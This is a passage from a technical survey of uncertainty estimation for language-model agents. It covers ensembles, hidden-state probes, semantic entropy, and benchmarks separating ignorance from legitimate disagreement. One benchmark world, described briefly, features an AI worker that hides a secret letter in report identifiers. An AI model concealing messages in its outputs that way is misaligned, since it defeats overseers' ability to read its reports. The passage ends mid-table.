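Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The first term on the right exists only because members disagree. Scores based on disagreement cannot measure the second. According to the fitted curves, making the models ten times larger reduces the first term by 17% to 37% and the second by 32% to 53%, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the error even as it shrinks.

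This share depends on the estimate of $E$, which nobody knows exactly, and for some estimates it grows only slowly. Another limitation is that the result concerns separately trained base models. In an ensemble of adapters on one very large model, the model's size reduces disagreement, and the shared pretraining removes most of what remains.

### What an agent can afford at each step

The table lists what each method requires to make $k$ predictions. Samplawski and colleagues usually trained an adapter in 5 to 20 minutes, so for most methods the repeated passes while the agent runs take the most compute.

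| Method | Extra training | Work at each check |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | $k$ complete trainings | $k$ passes, with $k$ models stored |
| Dropout | none beyond normal fine-tuning | $k$ passes |
| LoRA ensemble | $k$ adapters | $k$ passes, with one large model stored |
| BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB | one adapter | $k$ passes |
| Laplace | one adapter and its curvature | slower than one pass, with very high memory use |
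| Epinet or small networks | small networks only | one large pass and $k$ small ones |
| Gradient score | none | one forward and one backward pass |
| Answers from different models | none | ten answers in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests |
| Spectral decomposition | none | up to 100 answers, plus the clarified questions |

Most of these methods require access to the model's weights. A firm that rents a closed model can usually apply only the last two, which work from the model's written answers.

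Checking every token would be wasteful. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which computes mutual information between adapters token by token, notes that the adapters agree trivially on most of the code they write, such as brackets and keywords. It cites a method that pauses a model when its entropy is high, which happened at 4% to 12% of tokens. But screening by entropy would miss confident mistakes, where Hamidieh and colleagues found comparing models most useful. It makes more sense to choose which steps to check by their consequences. If a task takes 40 steps and only one of them pays an invoice, ten adapters need ten passes to check that step and 400 to check them all.

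Ten passes are enough only if the adapters score an action that the agent has already written. Current agents often write long reasoning before they act, and adapters given the text "the invoice is valid, so I will pay it" will probably all assign payment a high probability. Testing whether they would have produced a different decision requires each adapter to generate its own reasoning from the original invoice, which takes about as much compute as running the step ten times. That may be acceptable before a large payment, but not every time the agent opens a file.

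## Signals read from a model's activations and from its reaction to a hint

Ten passes through a large model are too many for every step an agent takes. A probe needs only the pass that the agent makes anyway. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token by a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list $h$ as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Most probes are linear:

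$$\text{score}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To train a probe, a developer runs the model on many examples, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, labels each example 0 or 1, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the score predicts the label, leaving the language model unchanged.

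Tomov and colleagues proved that a single prediction can't reveal the kind of uncertainty behind it, but their proof doesn't cover hidden states, which can contain more information than the prediction. An agent may give a 50% chance of payment both to invoices the clerks disagree about and to invoices covered by a rule it never learned, even though its hidden states differ between the two groups. A probe could then separate the groups if someone could supply the right labels.

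Nobody can observe epistemic uncertainty directly, so developers train probes on substitute labels. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts these labels by whether they come from reference answers, a language model's judgments, or another uncertainty method's scores. Nearly all the probes it lists predict whether an answer is correct. An error is a reasonable sign of ignorance when a question has one right answer, but not when clerks would handle the same invoice differently. If an action counts as correct only when it matches the one recorded decision, half the actions count as wrong on invoices where clerks split evenly. The best possible probe then gives those actions a score of 50%, as output probability already does.

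### Labels from a larger model

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt at a better label. It assumes that a larger model knows more than a small one from the same family. If the small model is unsure of the next token and the larger one is sure, the token was knowable, so the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic. If both are unsure, the paper calls the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

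Their main experiment used only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to being unsure among four to eight equally likely options. Of these, they kept the tokens on which the larger model's entropy was either below 0.2 bits or within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They used this narrow band because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could otherwise succeed just by reading off the small model's entropy. They also balanced the two classes for each preceding token, since any model tends to be unsure after a period, for instance. They trained the probes on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model couldn't have memorized them.

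The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on a middle layer of the small model. The second column shows how well the small model's entropy did by itself.

| Small and larger model | Entropy, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
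| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The last three columns show the same probes on kinds of text they weren't trained on. The probes lost accuracy but still did much better than chance, so they hadn't learned only cues specific to Wikipedia. The choice of layer made a large difference on these texts. For the first pair, a probe on the last layer scored 0.65 on the parliamentary proceedings, compared with 0.79 for the middle layer. Some of the probes' success may still come from shallow cues, because a probe on the first layer of Pythia 1.4B picked up much of the distinction before the model had done much processing.

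A gate's task would be harder than the one in this experiment, which left out all the tokens on which the larger model was moderately sure. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those tokens and separated the classes at 1 bit, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83, and classification near the boundary was no better than chance. The test sets also contained equal numbers of both classes, whereas in ordinary text the larger model is rarely sure of a token that leaves the small one with 2 to 3 bits of entropy. The researchers also trained a nonlinear probe on the natural mix to predict the larger model's entropy. With a cutoff of 1 bit, 70% of the tokens it flagged were ones the larger model was sure of, but it flagged only 14% of all such tokens. Giving rare cases more weight in training raised that share to 27%, but then only about half of the flags were correct.

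The more basic objection is that a larger model's confidence only approximates what can be known. A village's population is on record, but if neither model has learned it, the uncertainty is labeled aleatoric-like. Conversely, a larger model that has memorized a passage is confident about wording the writer could have chosen differently, so a free choice is labeled as a missing fact. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that the choice between the 30B and 65B models made little difference, and a probe trained on labels from one still scored 0.87 on labels from the other. But those two models learned from similar data and probably have many of the same gaps.

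This objection is serious for the agent that handles invoices. A larger model trained on the same records would also have seen no example of the firm's rule and would assign payment a 50% probability, so the label would be "aleatoric-like" and the gate would let the agent guess. Comparing model sizes reveals only what the small model failed to learn from its data, so it can't detect a rule missing from that data. The developers of the strongest models also have no larger model to provide labels.

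The method doesn't address confident mistakes either. Ahdritz and colleagues label only tokens on which the small model is visibly unsure, and assume it is rarely "delusionally confident". The method would never apply such a probe to an agent that is 99% sure it should pay when the rule is to hold.

They tried to make labels from the database Wikidata instead of from a larger model. A question asking who wrote a book has one answer, while a question asking for a book by a given author has many. They couldn't write a varied enough set of prompts before publication, so the larger model remained their only source of ground-truth labels.

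### Showing the model a possible answer

Their second method needs no training. It assumes that a hint should affect a model's output if the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but not if the model has learned that the outcome varies. Johnson and colleagues use a similar idea when they train a model on pairs of answers, but the second method relies on whatever the model learned from ordinary text.

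Suppose the model is unsure how to continue a prompt $x$. The method takes the model's most probable next tokens $t_1,\dots,t_k$ as candidate answers. For each candidate it builds a longer prompt, which contains $x$ followed by the candidate, then a marker that a new document begins, then $x$ again. It runs the model on each of these and records the lowest entropy that any hint produces:

$$s(x)=\min_i\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\,t_i,\,\text{new document},\,x)\big)$$

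A low value means that some hint made the model nearly certain, which the method treats as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The hint doesn't have to be true, because the method only tests whether the model adopts it. For the invoice, the prompt could include an identical earlier invoice marked "hold". This one precedent should move the model far from 50% if it doesn't know the rule, but leave it near 50% if it has learned that clerks split over such invoices.

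Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that a language model can learn to behave like this. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of bits. The first bit gave the type of question, the next bits identified the question, and the answer was a single bit. For one type, the researchers drew each answer at random once and kept it fixed, so the model could memorize it. For the other, they drew a new answer every time. During training, the same question sometimes appeared twice in one prompt, so the model could copy the earlier answer.

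In the examples shown, the trained model at first gave both answers about equal probability for both types of question. After a hint, it adopted the suggested answer to the first type, even when the suggestion was wrong, and left its prediction unchanged for the second. The network had learned to copy selectively, but the first bit marked which kind of uncertainty it faced, and real text, such as an invoice, has no such bit.

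The hint test did much worse on real models. With labels again taken from a larger model, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 for LLaMA 7B when the larger model was LLaMA 30B, compared with 0.56 for entropy alone. When the larger model was LLaMA 65B, it reached 0.68 for the 7B model and 0.61 for the 30B model. The probes had scored above 0.9 on the same kind of task. Many of the hint test's failures occurred where the larger model itself seemed to lack knowledge, so some may be due to wrong labels.

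The test did little better than chance on three Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. Pythia tends to repeat whatever stands earlier in the prompt, regardless of the question, so its copying doesn't indicate epistemic uncertainty. The researchers didn't find the cause, but they suspect it lies in how each model family's training data marked the boundaries between documents. In LLaMA, removing the marker between the hint and the repeated prompt lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. Part of LLaMA's score also seems to reflect how readily a prompt provokes copying, since hints made of random tokens, most of which can't have been sensible answers, still gave an AUROC of 0.61.

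Copying would be an even greater problem for a deployed agent, because developers train agents to follow instructions and use the examples they receive. An agent may follow one precedent from the accounts department whether or not it has learned that clerks differ, and the test would indicate ignorance in both cases. The test also doesn't help with confident mistakes, since the entropy is already low before any hint.

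The probes in this work use hidden states but need labels from a larger model. The test that needs no labels uses the model's output and is far less accurate. The work therefore doesn't show that hidden states can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without labels, although Lin and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

The model has to write about ten answers to get one semantic entropy score. To avoid this, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict the score from a single pass. For each training question, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable token and saved its hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy, and labeled the question "high" or "low". They chose the dividing line that made the scores on each side as close together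 as possible. The probe is a linear classifier that predicts this label from the hidden state, and training it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The researchers tested five models, from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B, on four sets of factual questions. For short answers, the probes predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did nearly as well when they read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A gate can therefore use them to stop an agent before it starts an action.

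Kossen and colleagues also checked whether the probe followed the model's uncertainty or just recognized difficult questions. They gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, though the probe had seen no such passages in training. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell as well. An agent's score should therefore drop once it looks up the missing order number.

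But a probe can't be better than the label it is trained on. Semantic entropy can't distinguish a split among the clerks from a rule the model hasn't learned, so both kinds of invoice get the label "high", and even a perfect probe would give them the same score. An invoice the agent is confidently wrong about gets the label "low". The hidden state may contain the difference between these cases, but training on semantic entropy doesn't teach the probe to detect it.

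BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy simply because they have few possible answers. The probe for Llama-2-7B reached very high AUROCs on this set even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think it was mostly recognizing yes-or-no questions rather than detecting what the model knew.

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) makes the same criticism of hallucination detectors in general, and instead looks for epistemic uncertainty in disagreement between a model's "experts", the parallel subnetworks that many current models contain. The link between this disagreement and ignorance comes from earlier work on vision models. The experts also learn together as parts of one network, so they may disagree because they have different functions, which is not a reason to stop an agent.

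### Comparing a model with a better-prompted version of itself

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* starts from the definition that the semantic-entropy label ignores, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's prediction. Since the truth is unknown, the method replaces it with an ideal model that has the same weights but a perfect prompt. If $h^*$ is the ideal model's last hidden state, $h$ the actual one, and $W$ the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, then

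$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ideal}}\,\|\,p)\;\le\;2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^*-h\rVert.$$

The closer the two hidden states are, the smaller the error can be. The ideal prompt is unknown too, so the method guesses how the ideal model would differ. For questions about a supplied document, it assumes the two models differ in how much they rely on the document, how well they understand it, and how honest they are.

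To find the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to honesty, the method runs the same examples with instructions to be honest and with instructions to be a liar, subtracts the hidden states, and takes the main direction of the differences. For reliance on the document, it contrasts instructions to look at the document with instructions to use the model's own knowledge. For understanding, it compares the original document with a copy that has the correct answer added at the end. The final score is a weighted sum of how strongly the three directions are active. It takes three vector multiplications and needs only 256 labeled examples.

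On three question sets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.78. The method beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. It beat an ordinary correctness probe in only five when both were trained on the same number of examples, but it generalized better than the probe when the researchers trained on one question set and tested on another.

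The score is derived as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it is closer to a correctness probe. The researchers assume that each of the ideal model's activations is a fixed multiple of the actual one, and they choose the multiples to predict whether answers are right or wrong. They evaluate the score on the same basis, so the experiments don't test whether it stays low when people legitimately differ. The three directions also don't behave like stable components of ignorance. Ranking answers by reliance on the document worked fairly well for Mistral on scientific papers, but did worse than random for Llama 3.1 on stories.

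The ideal model also can't supply every fact that the weights lack, because it uses a single prompt chosen to work best on average over all inputs. If the firm's rule is in neither the weights nor that prompt, the ideal model guesses too, and the gap between the two models can be zero even though the distance from the clerks is large.

### How much more the hidden state contains

If hidden states held much information that never reaches the output, probes should clearly outperform output scores. Liang and colleagues tested this by predicting whether answers were correct. They trained one kind of probe on four nested sets of features. The first set contains the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and each later set adds features from further inside the model. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of open factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and on the multiple-choice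 test MMLU.

| Information available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| The above and token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| The above and hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| The above and the updates from each component | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Adding hidden states to the token probabilities improved predictions of correctness by 0.4 to 3.6 points. For the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was never more than 0.8 points. Liang and colleagues also tested the part of the hidden state that hardly affects the output. It predicted correctness well by itself but added almost nothing to the rest, so it held little additional information about errors.

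The gains were largest among confident answers to open questions, where a gate on output probability is weakest. A probe that takes little compute may therefore be worth adding to such a gate even if it helps only a little on average.

These results leave open whether a hidden state separates ignorance from variation among people. Liang and colleagues explicitly set that distinction aside and used questions with one accepted answer. Tomov and colleagues' theorems show that on such questions the output is already a good guide to ignorance, so the hidden state can add less. It could add more on questions with several legitimate answers, where the output alone is uninformative.

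### What a probe would need to learn about people

The probes described here were trained on labels from a larger model, from the probed model's own samples, or from reference answers, and never on human choices about the same case. A firm that wants to know whether its agent has missed a rule needs labels that depend on what its clerks do.

Pairs of decisions could provide training targets for a probe. When two clerks independently decide the same invoice, the product of the agent's two prediction errors equals, on average, the squared distance between its predicted probability and the true one. Johnson and colleagues use this product to check a model's variances. Training a probe to predict it from the hidden state would reward the probe for distinguishing invoices on which clerks split evenly from invoices whose rule the agent doesn't know. Each product is very noisy, and a linear probe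 has thousands of weights to fit, so this would take many pairs. Reducing the hidden state to a few directions first, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* does, should lower the number of pairs needed.

Such a probe would add almost no computation, though only a firm with access to the model's hidden states could use it. It would be least reliable on new kinds of input. Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained directly on correctness matched their semantic-entropy probes on familiar question sets but scored 2 to 11 AUROC points lower on sets that neither had seen. On those unseen sets, even the semantic-entropy probes did worse than sampling ten answers. An agent is most likely to lack knowledge when it meets something its training data didn't cover, and the probe's training data may well not have covered it either.

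## Tests on questions where the source of the uncertainty is known

Most tests of uncertainty scores use questions with one right answer, such as trivia. A score that is high both when the model doesn't know the answer and when a question has several valid answers can do well on these tests, because the second case doesn't occur in them. A fairer test needs questions with several valid answers in known proportions, or questions that researchers have made uncertain in a known way. Several groups have built such tests since 2025.

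### Counting answers in Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues made two test sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, by adding answer distributions to existing collections of questions with several answers. They had a language model rephrase each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both the question's keyword and one of the accepted answers. A second model read each passage and rejected it if it didn't state the fact. For example, a passage describing Steve Jobs as the CEO of Apple doesn't count as evidence that he founded it. For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an answer distribution of roughly 35%, 36% and 29%.

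MAQA\* has 468 questions with an average entropy of 1.6 bits. AmbigQA\* has 2,553 questions whose answers vary less, with an average entropy of 0.9 bits. To measure a model's error on each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from it, grouped them by meaning, and computed the KL divergence from the Wikipedia proportions to the model's. They then compared pairs of questions and measured how often a score was higher for the question with the larger error. The result is on the same scale as AUROC.

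The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning. The table shows the range across these six models and includes the single-answer dataset TriviaQA for comparison.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
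| Reaction to a wrong answer in the prompt | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Probe with a small neural network | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information's performance dropped the most. It was the most consistent score on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA\*. The ensemble had only three members, each from a different company, so the result doesn't rule out better performance from larger ensembles or ensembles of adapters. The method in the third row resembles the hint test and was designed specifically for questions with several answers, but it did barely better than the others.

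The researchers trained these probes on the KL error itself, which gave them an advantage over most earlier probes. They were slightly ahead on MAQA\* but still weak, and Tomov and colleagues conclude that probes capture nothing beyond what the model's prediction already contains. The evidence for that is thin, because each MAQA\* probe learned from only about 310 questions, while a hidden state has thousands of numbers. When the probes only had to separate errors above 1 bit from smaller ones, their AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.71 on the two sets.

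The scores got worse as the true answers became more varied. On the questions with the most varied answers, many of the scores gave lower uncertainty to worse predictions, as the theory predicts when the true answers are close to an even split.

The problem got worse with model size on MAQA\*. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion version of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. The small model often could not produce any of the correct answers and gave widely varying guesses, so its entropy was a fair sign that it lacked the answers. The large model could produce more of the correct answers and spread its probability over them. On AmbigQA\*, the score hardly changed with size. Four models from one family are too few to extrapolate from, but these results give no reason to expect that stronger models alone will solve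 the problem.

Tomov and colleagues used counts in Wikipedia to stand for the truth. When they repeated the count in two other large text collections, they got similar proportions and similar scores. When they allowed for chance in the counts, the scores mostly fell further. But the proportions only describe how often articles mention a fact. People asked to name a princess in *Frozen* may not say Elsa twice as often as Anna just because Wikipedia mentions that answer twice as often. Tomov and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained model would reproduce its training data, and that Wikipedia is a reasonable sample of it. They concede that nobody has shown that language models approach these proportions even with unlimited data.

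A more serious objection for a gate is that KL error heavily penalizes a harmless lack of variety. A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong about the fire triangle, yet its KL error is about 2.7 bits, because the researchers assign a probability of 1% to any answer missing from its samples. A model that always answers "carbon", which is wrong, does score worse, at about 5.1 bits. Instruction-tuned models often give the same answer every time, so this problem affects half the models in the table. A score that fails to predict KL error might therefore still catch answers that nobody would give.

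### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* avoids this objection by marking each response only as right or wrong. It started from 592 questions in the original MAQA collection, and GPT-5 wrote three versions of each:

- A version with one valid answer, made by adding details that exclude the others.
- A version with several valid answers, any of which counts as correct, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
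- A vague version, made by removing something essential from the single-answer version. In one example, "When was that building constructed?" makes sense only once the user has said which building.

Human annotators checked and corrected the questions. The vague ones needed the most work, because GPT-5 tended to remove too much or too little. That left 539 complete triplets. Each triplet stays on one topic, and the models' answers were about equally long for all three versions, so topic and length can't explain much of the difference in scores.

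The researchers tested 16 scores on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. These models came out between July 2024 and April 2025, and none reasons at length before answering.

They compared the scores by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which imitates a gate. It rejects the most uncertain answers first, up to 75% of them, and tracks the accuracy of the answers that remain. The area under this accuracy curve is then compared with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that rejects every wrong answer first:

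$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong. After zero, one, two and three rejections, the oracle's accuracy is 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, while random rejection averages 75% throughout. A score that rejects the wrong answer second gets 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%. The gains over random rejection add up to 42 points for the score and 75 for the oracle, so the score's PRR is 0.56. Random rejection has a PRR of 0, and a score worse than random has a negative PRR.

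The table gives the average PRR over the five models. A response to a vague question counts as correct only if the model asks for clarification or declines to answer. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled probability falls on answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus vague questions | All three versions |
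|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did worse, on average, when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Semantic density and stated confidence, the two best scores on single-answer questions, declined the most when several answers were valid.

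Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers, because the answers share the probability. If a model splits its probability equally among ten desert animals, each gets 10%. A score based on the answer's probability is then $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, even though every answer is correct. Repeated samples also name different animals, so scores that measure disagreement between samples rise too.

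The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Accuracy, one valid answer | Semantic entropy, one / several | Stated confidence, one / several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.611 / 0.640 | 0.427 / 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 0.605 / 0.484 | 0.437 / 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 65% | 0.533 / 0.530 | 0.572 / 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 0.743 / 0.237 | 0.764 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 0.454 / 0.252 | 0.855 / 0.295 |

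For semantic entropy, the drop comes mostly from the two most accurate models. This fits the result for Gemma on MAQA\*. A model that knows many valid answers spreads its probability over them, whereas a weaker model's spread more often means that it is guessing. The figures for GPT-4.1 are noisy because it got only 28 single-answer and 44 several-answer questions wrong. Splitting probability among ten animals doesn't explain why stated confidence fell so far. The researchers showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct, which should be easy for a model that knows the desert animals.

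Vague questions have the opposite effect, because a model that has settled on one reading tends to give its answer a high probability and repeat it when sampled again. In the examples from Gemma, uncertainty was lower for vague questions than for wrong answers. The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did. The prompt probably contributed to this by telling them to give only a short answer.

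A threshold on a single score can't correct for both effects. If the clerks legitimately differ about an invoice, the score is too high and the agent stops needlessly. Raising the threshold to prevent this also lets through more cases where a supervisor wrote "pay the usual amount" and the agent guessed the amount.

### Coins, dice and simulated worlds

In games of chance, the true distribution is known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", and recorded the token probabilities. They sampled each prompt five times, and five more times with a word such as "fair" or "randomly" added. Every response was a possible outcome, but both models answered "heads" on every flip and "4" on every roll. Even when the prompt called the coin fair, each gave heads a probability of more than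 99%. Telling GPT-4.1 to choose a Shakespeare play uniformly at random lowered the probability of its choice from 66% to 20%, still far above the correct 2.6%.

Yet both models could state the right odds in words. GPT-4.1 has about 4 bits of epistemic uncertainty about a fair coin by the KL definition, but this is hardly due to a lack of information about how coins work. KL measures the error in the probabilities of a model's answers, and some of that error comes from habits acquired in training. If an agent has a habit of paying invoices that the clerks split over, its entropy will be near zero and no gate on entropy will stop it. A clerk might have made any one of these payments, but the agent pays all of the invoices, while the clerks would have paid half.

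Coins test whether a model reproduces a distribution it already knows. *ProbabilityBench* (October 2026) tests whether models can learn one. Dai and colleagues wrote the rules of three simulated worlds, so they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome given what the model sees. In one world, an AI worker files reports under a 16-letter identifier. Half the time it hides a secret letter in the identifier, at a position that depends on the type of report. The model reads a memo with the identifier and a range of $m$ letters that includes the secret one, and must say how likely it is that the worker hid the letter. If the worker did, the letter at that position is always in the range. If not, it is there by chance, with probability $m/26$. When the letter is in the range, the correct answer is therefore

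$$\frac{1}{1+m/26}=\frac{26}{26+m},$$

or 87% for a range of four letters. The remaining 13% is aleatoric, since nothing in the memo could reduce it. The memo never mentions the positions, so a model has to infer them from earlier memos and their outcomes. If it fails, its prediction is further off, and the KL divergence measures exactly how much.

The other two worlds concern whether scientific papers are accepted and whether companies default. Half of the 16 models tested were "decision models", built to return a probability instead of text. With 25 example memos, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average error on papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on companies and hidden letters.

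More examples didn't reliably reduce error. On papers, the average error of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 nats without examples to 0.411 with 50. The published entropies imply that always giving the overall acceptance rate of 24%, regardless of the memo, would have produced an error of about 0.36, which is lower than Luna's with 50 examples. The error of the decision model Jev fell from 0.248 to 0.203. Luna did better when it could write a program. In one run, with the exact secret letter visible, it worked out the hidden positions from 50 memos, and its program classified 500 new memos as accurately as the information allowed, but the program returned a probability of 100% where the correct figure was 96%.

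Dai and colleagues also used their worlds to examine learning from several answers per case. Suppose every case is an even split and a firm collects two answers to each. About a quarter of the cases will show two yeses, a quarter two noes, and half one of each. These shares make the cases look different, though all are identical. In the experiments, when there were few answers per case, a model fitted to such shares matched them well, but its estimates of the true probabilities were still considerably off. A firm that asks two clerks about each invoice should therefore use the pairs to estimate a variance, as Johnson and colleagues do, rather than treat the observed shares as the real shares among clerks.

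*ProbabilityBench* scores the probabilities that models report and doesn't test whether another signal, such as disagreement between adapters, could reveal the errors. Because it gives the exact error for every case, it would be a better basis for such a test than counts from Wikipedia. Researchers have so far used MAQA\* and the question triplets only on models from April 2025 or earlier.

### Whether the two-way division survives a conversation

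The vague questions don't fit neatly into either kind of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The date depends on the country, and the question lacks that context. The model may know all the dates, so it doesn't lack knowledge of the world, and the user has one country in mind, so the right answer doesn't vary either. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a large set of Google queries are ambiguous in some such way.

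They use cases like this to argue against the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, partly because the definitions contradict one another. The learner's epistemic uncertainty, for example, is maximal by one definition and almost zero by another. Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data will never remove the resulting error, so some researchers call it aleatoric. Others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. Many methods compute one kind of uncertainty by subtracting the other from the total, so a disagreement about how to define one affects both.

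The other part concerns conversation. When the user sends the film question, no amount of training data would reveal which country they mean, so the uncertainty is irreducible given that text. But a single follow-up question would settle it, so it is also reducible. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, two engineers who had met the same puzzle in their field. On one reading, the uncertainty is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, then aleatoric, and it becomes epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question, so the label would depend only on what somebody intends to do about the uncertainty.

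Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, start from the same engineers' work and reach a more useful conclusion. They agree that the division has no meaning in the abstract, but they give it one relative to the "experiments" available. An experiment can be a question to the user, a search or a change to the prompt. Epistemic uncertainty is whatever these could be expected to remove. If $x$ is what the agent has read, $y$ its answer and $c$ the result of the experiment, this is

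$$I(y;c\mid x)\;=\;H\big(p(y\mid x)\big)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[H\big(p(y\mid x,c)\big)\Big],$$

the entropy now minus the average entropy afterward. It has the same form as the mutual information between hypotheses, but the unknown is a piece of context instead of the right model of the clerks.

Suppose some invoices have no order number, and the goods have arrived for half of them. Clerks pay 90% of the invoices whose goods have arrived and 10% of the rest. An agent that hasn't seen the warehouse records assigns payment a probability of 50%, which is 1 bit of entropy. If it can look up the records, its entropy falls to 0.47 bits whether or not the goods have arrived, so 0.53 bits of the original entropy are epistemic. The whole bit is aleatoric for an agent with the same model but no access to the records and nobody to ask.

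It isn't a problem for a gate if a label changes with the agent's options. The relative definition simply adopts entropy, so it doesn't settle the dispute about which measure to use, but a developer can state the definition precisely and test it.

Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the two terms are useful in training and in choosing which examples to label, provided that researchers define them. They also accept that another program can apply a threshold more easily to a number than to an explanation in words. They advise starting with the practical task, such as abstaining, and combining whichever scores help. One method they cite separately checks whether an input is far from the training data and whether the prediction is uncertain, and either check can stop the model.

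### Estimating what a clarification would settle

To apply the formula, an agent has to guess what the user might say before asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues review several methods that use the language model for this. In Zhang and Choi's (2023) method, the model generates possible interpretations of the question and answers each one, and the score is the entropy of all the answers together. Hou and colleagues (2024) subtract the average entropy within each interpretation, which gives the expected gain from clarifying. In their tests, this difference detected ambiguous questions better than total entropy did. They called it aleatoric because it comes from the question, but they also recommended reducing it by asking the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible, so this is a contradiction. Walha and colleagues use the same subtraction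 and labels in their split between clarified questions.

The subtraction matters in practice. Suppose a supervisor tells the agent to "deal with the Miller invoice", but Miller has sent two. The table gives the agent's chance of paying under each reading, with amounts in bits.

| If the first invoice is meant | If the second is meant | Entropy of all answers | Gain from asking which one |
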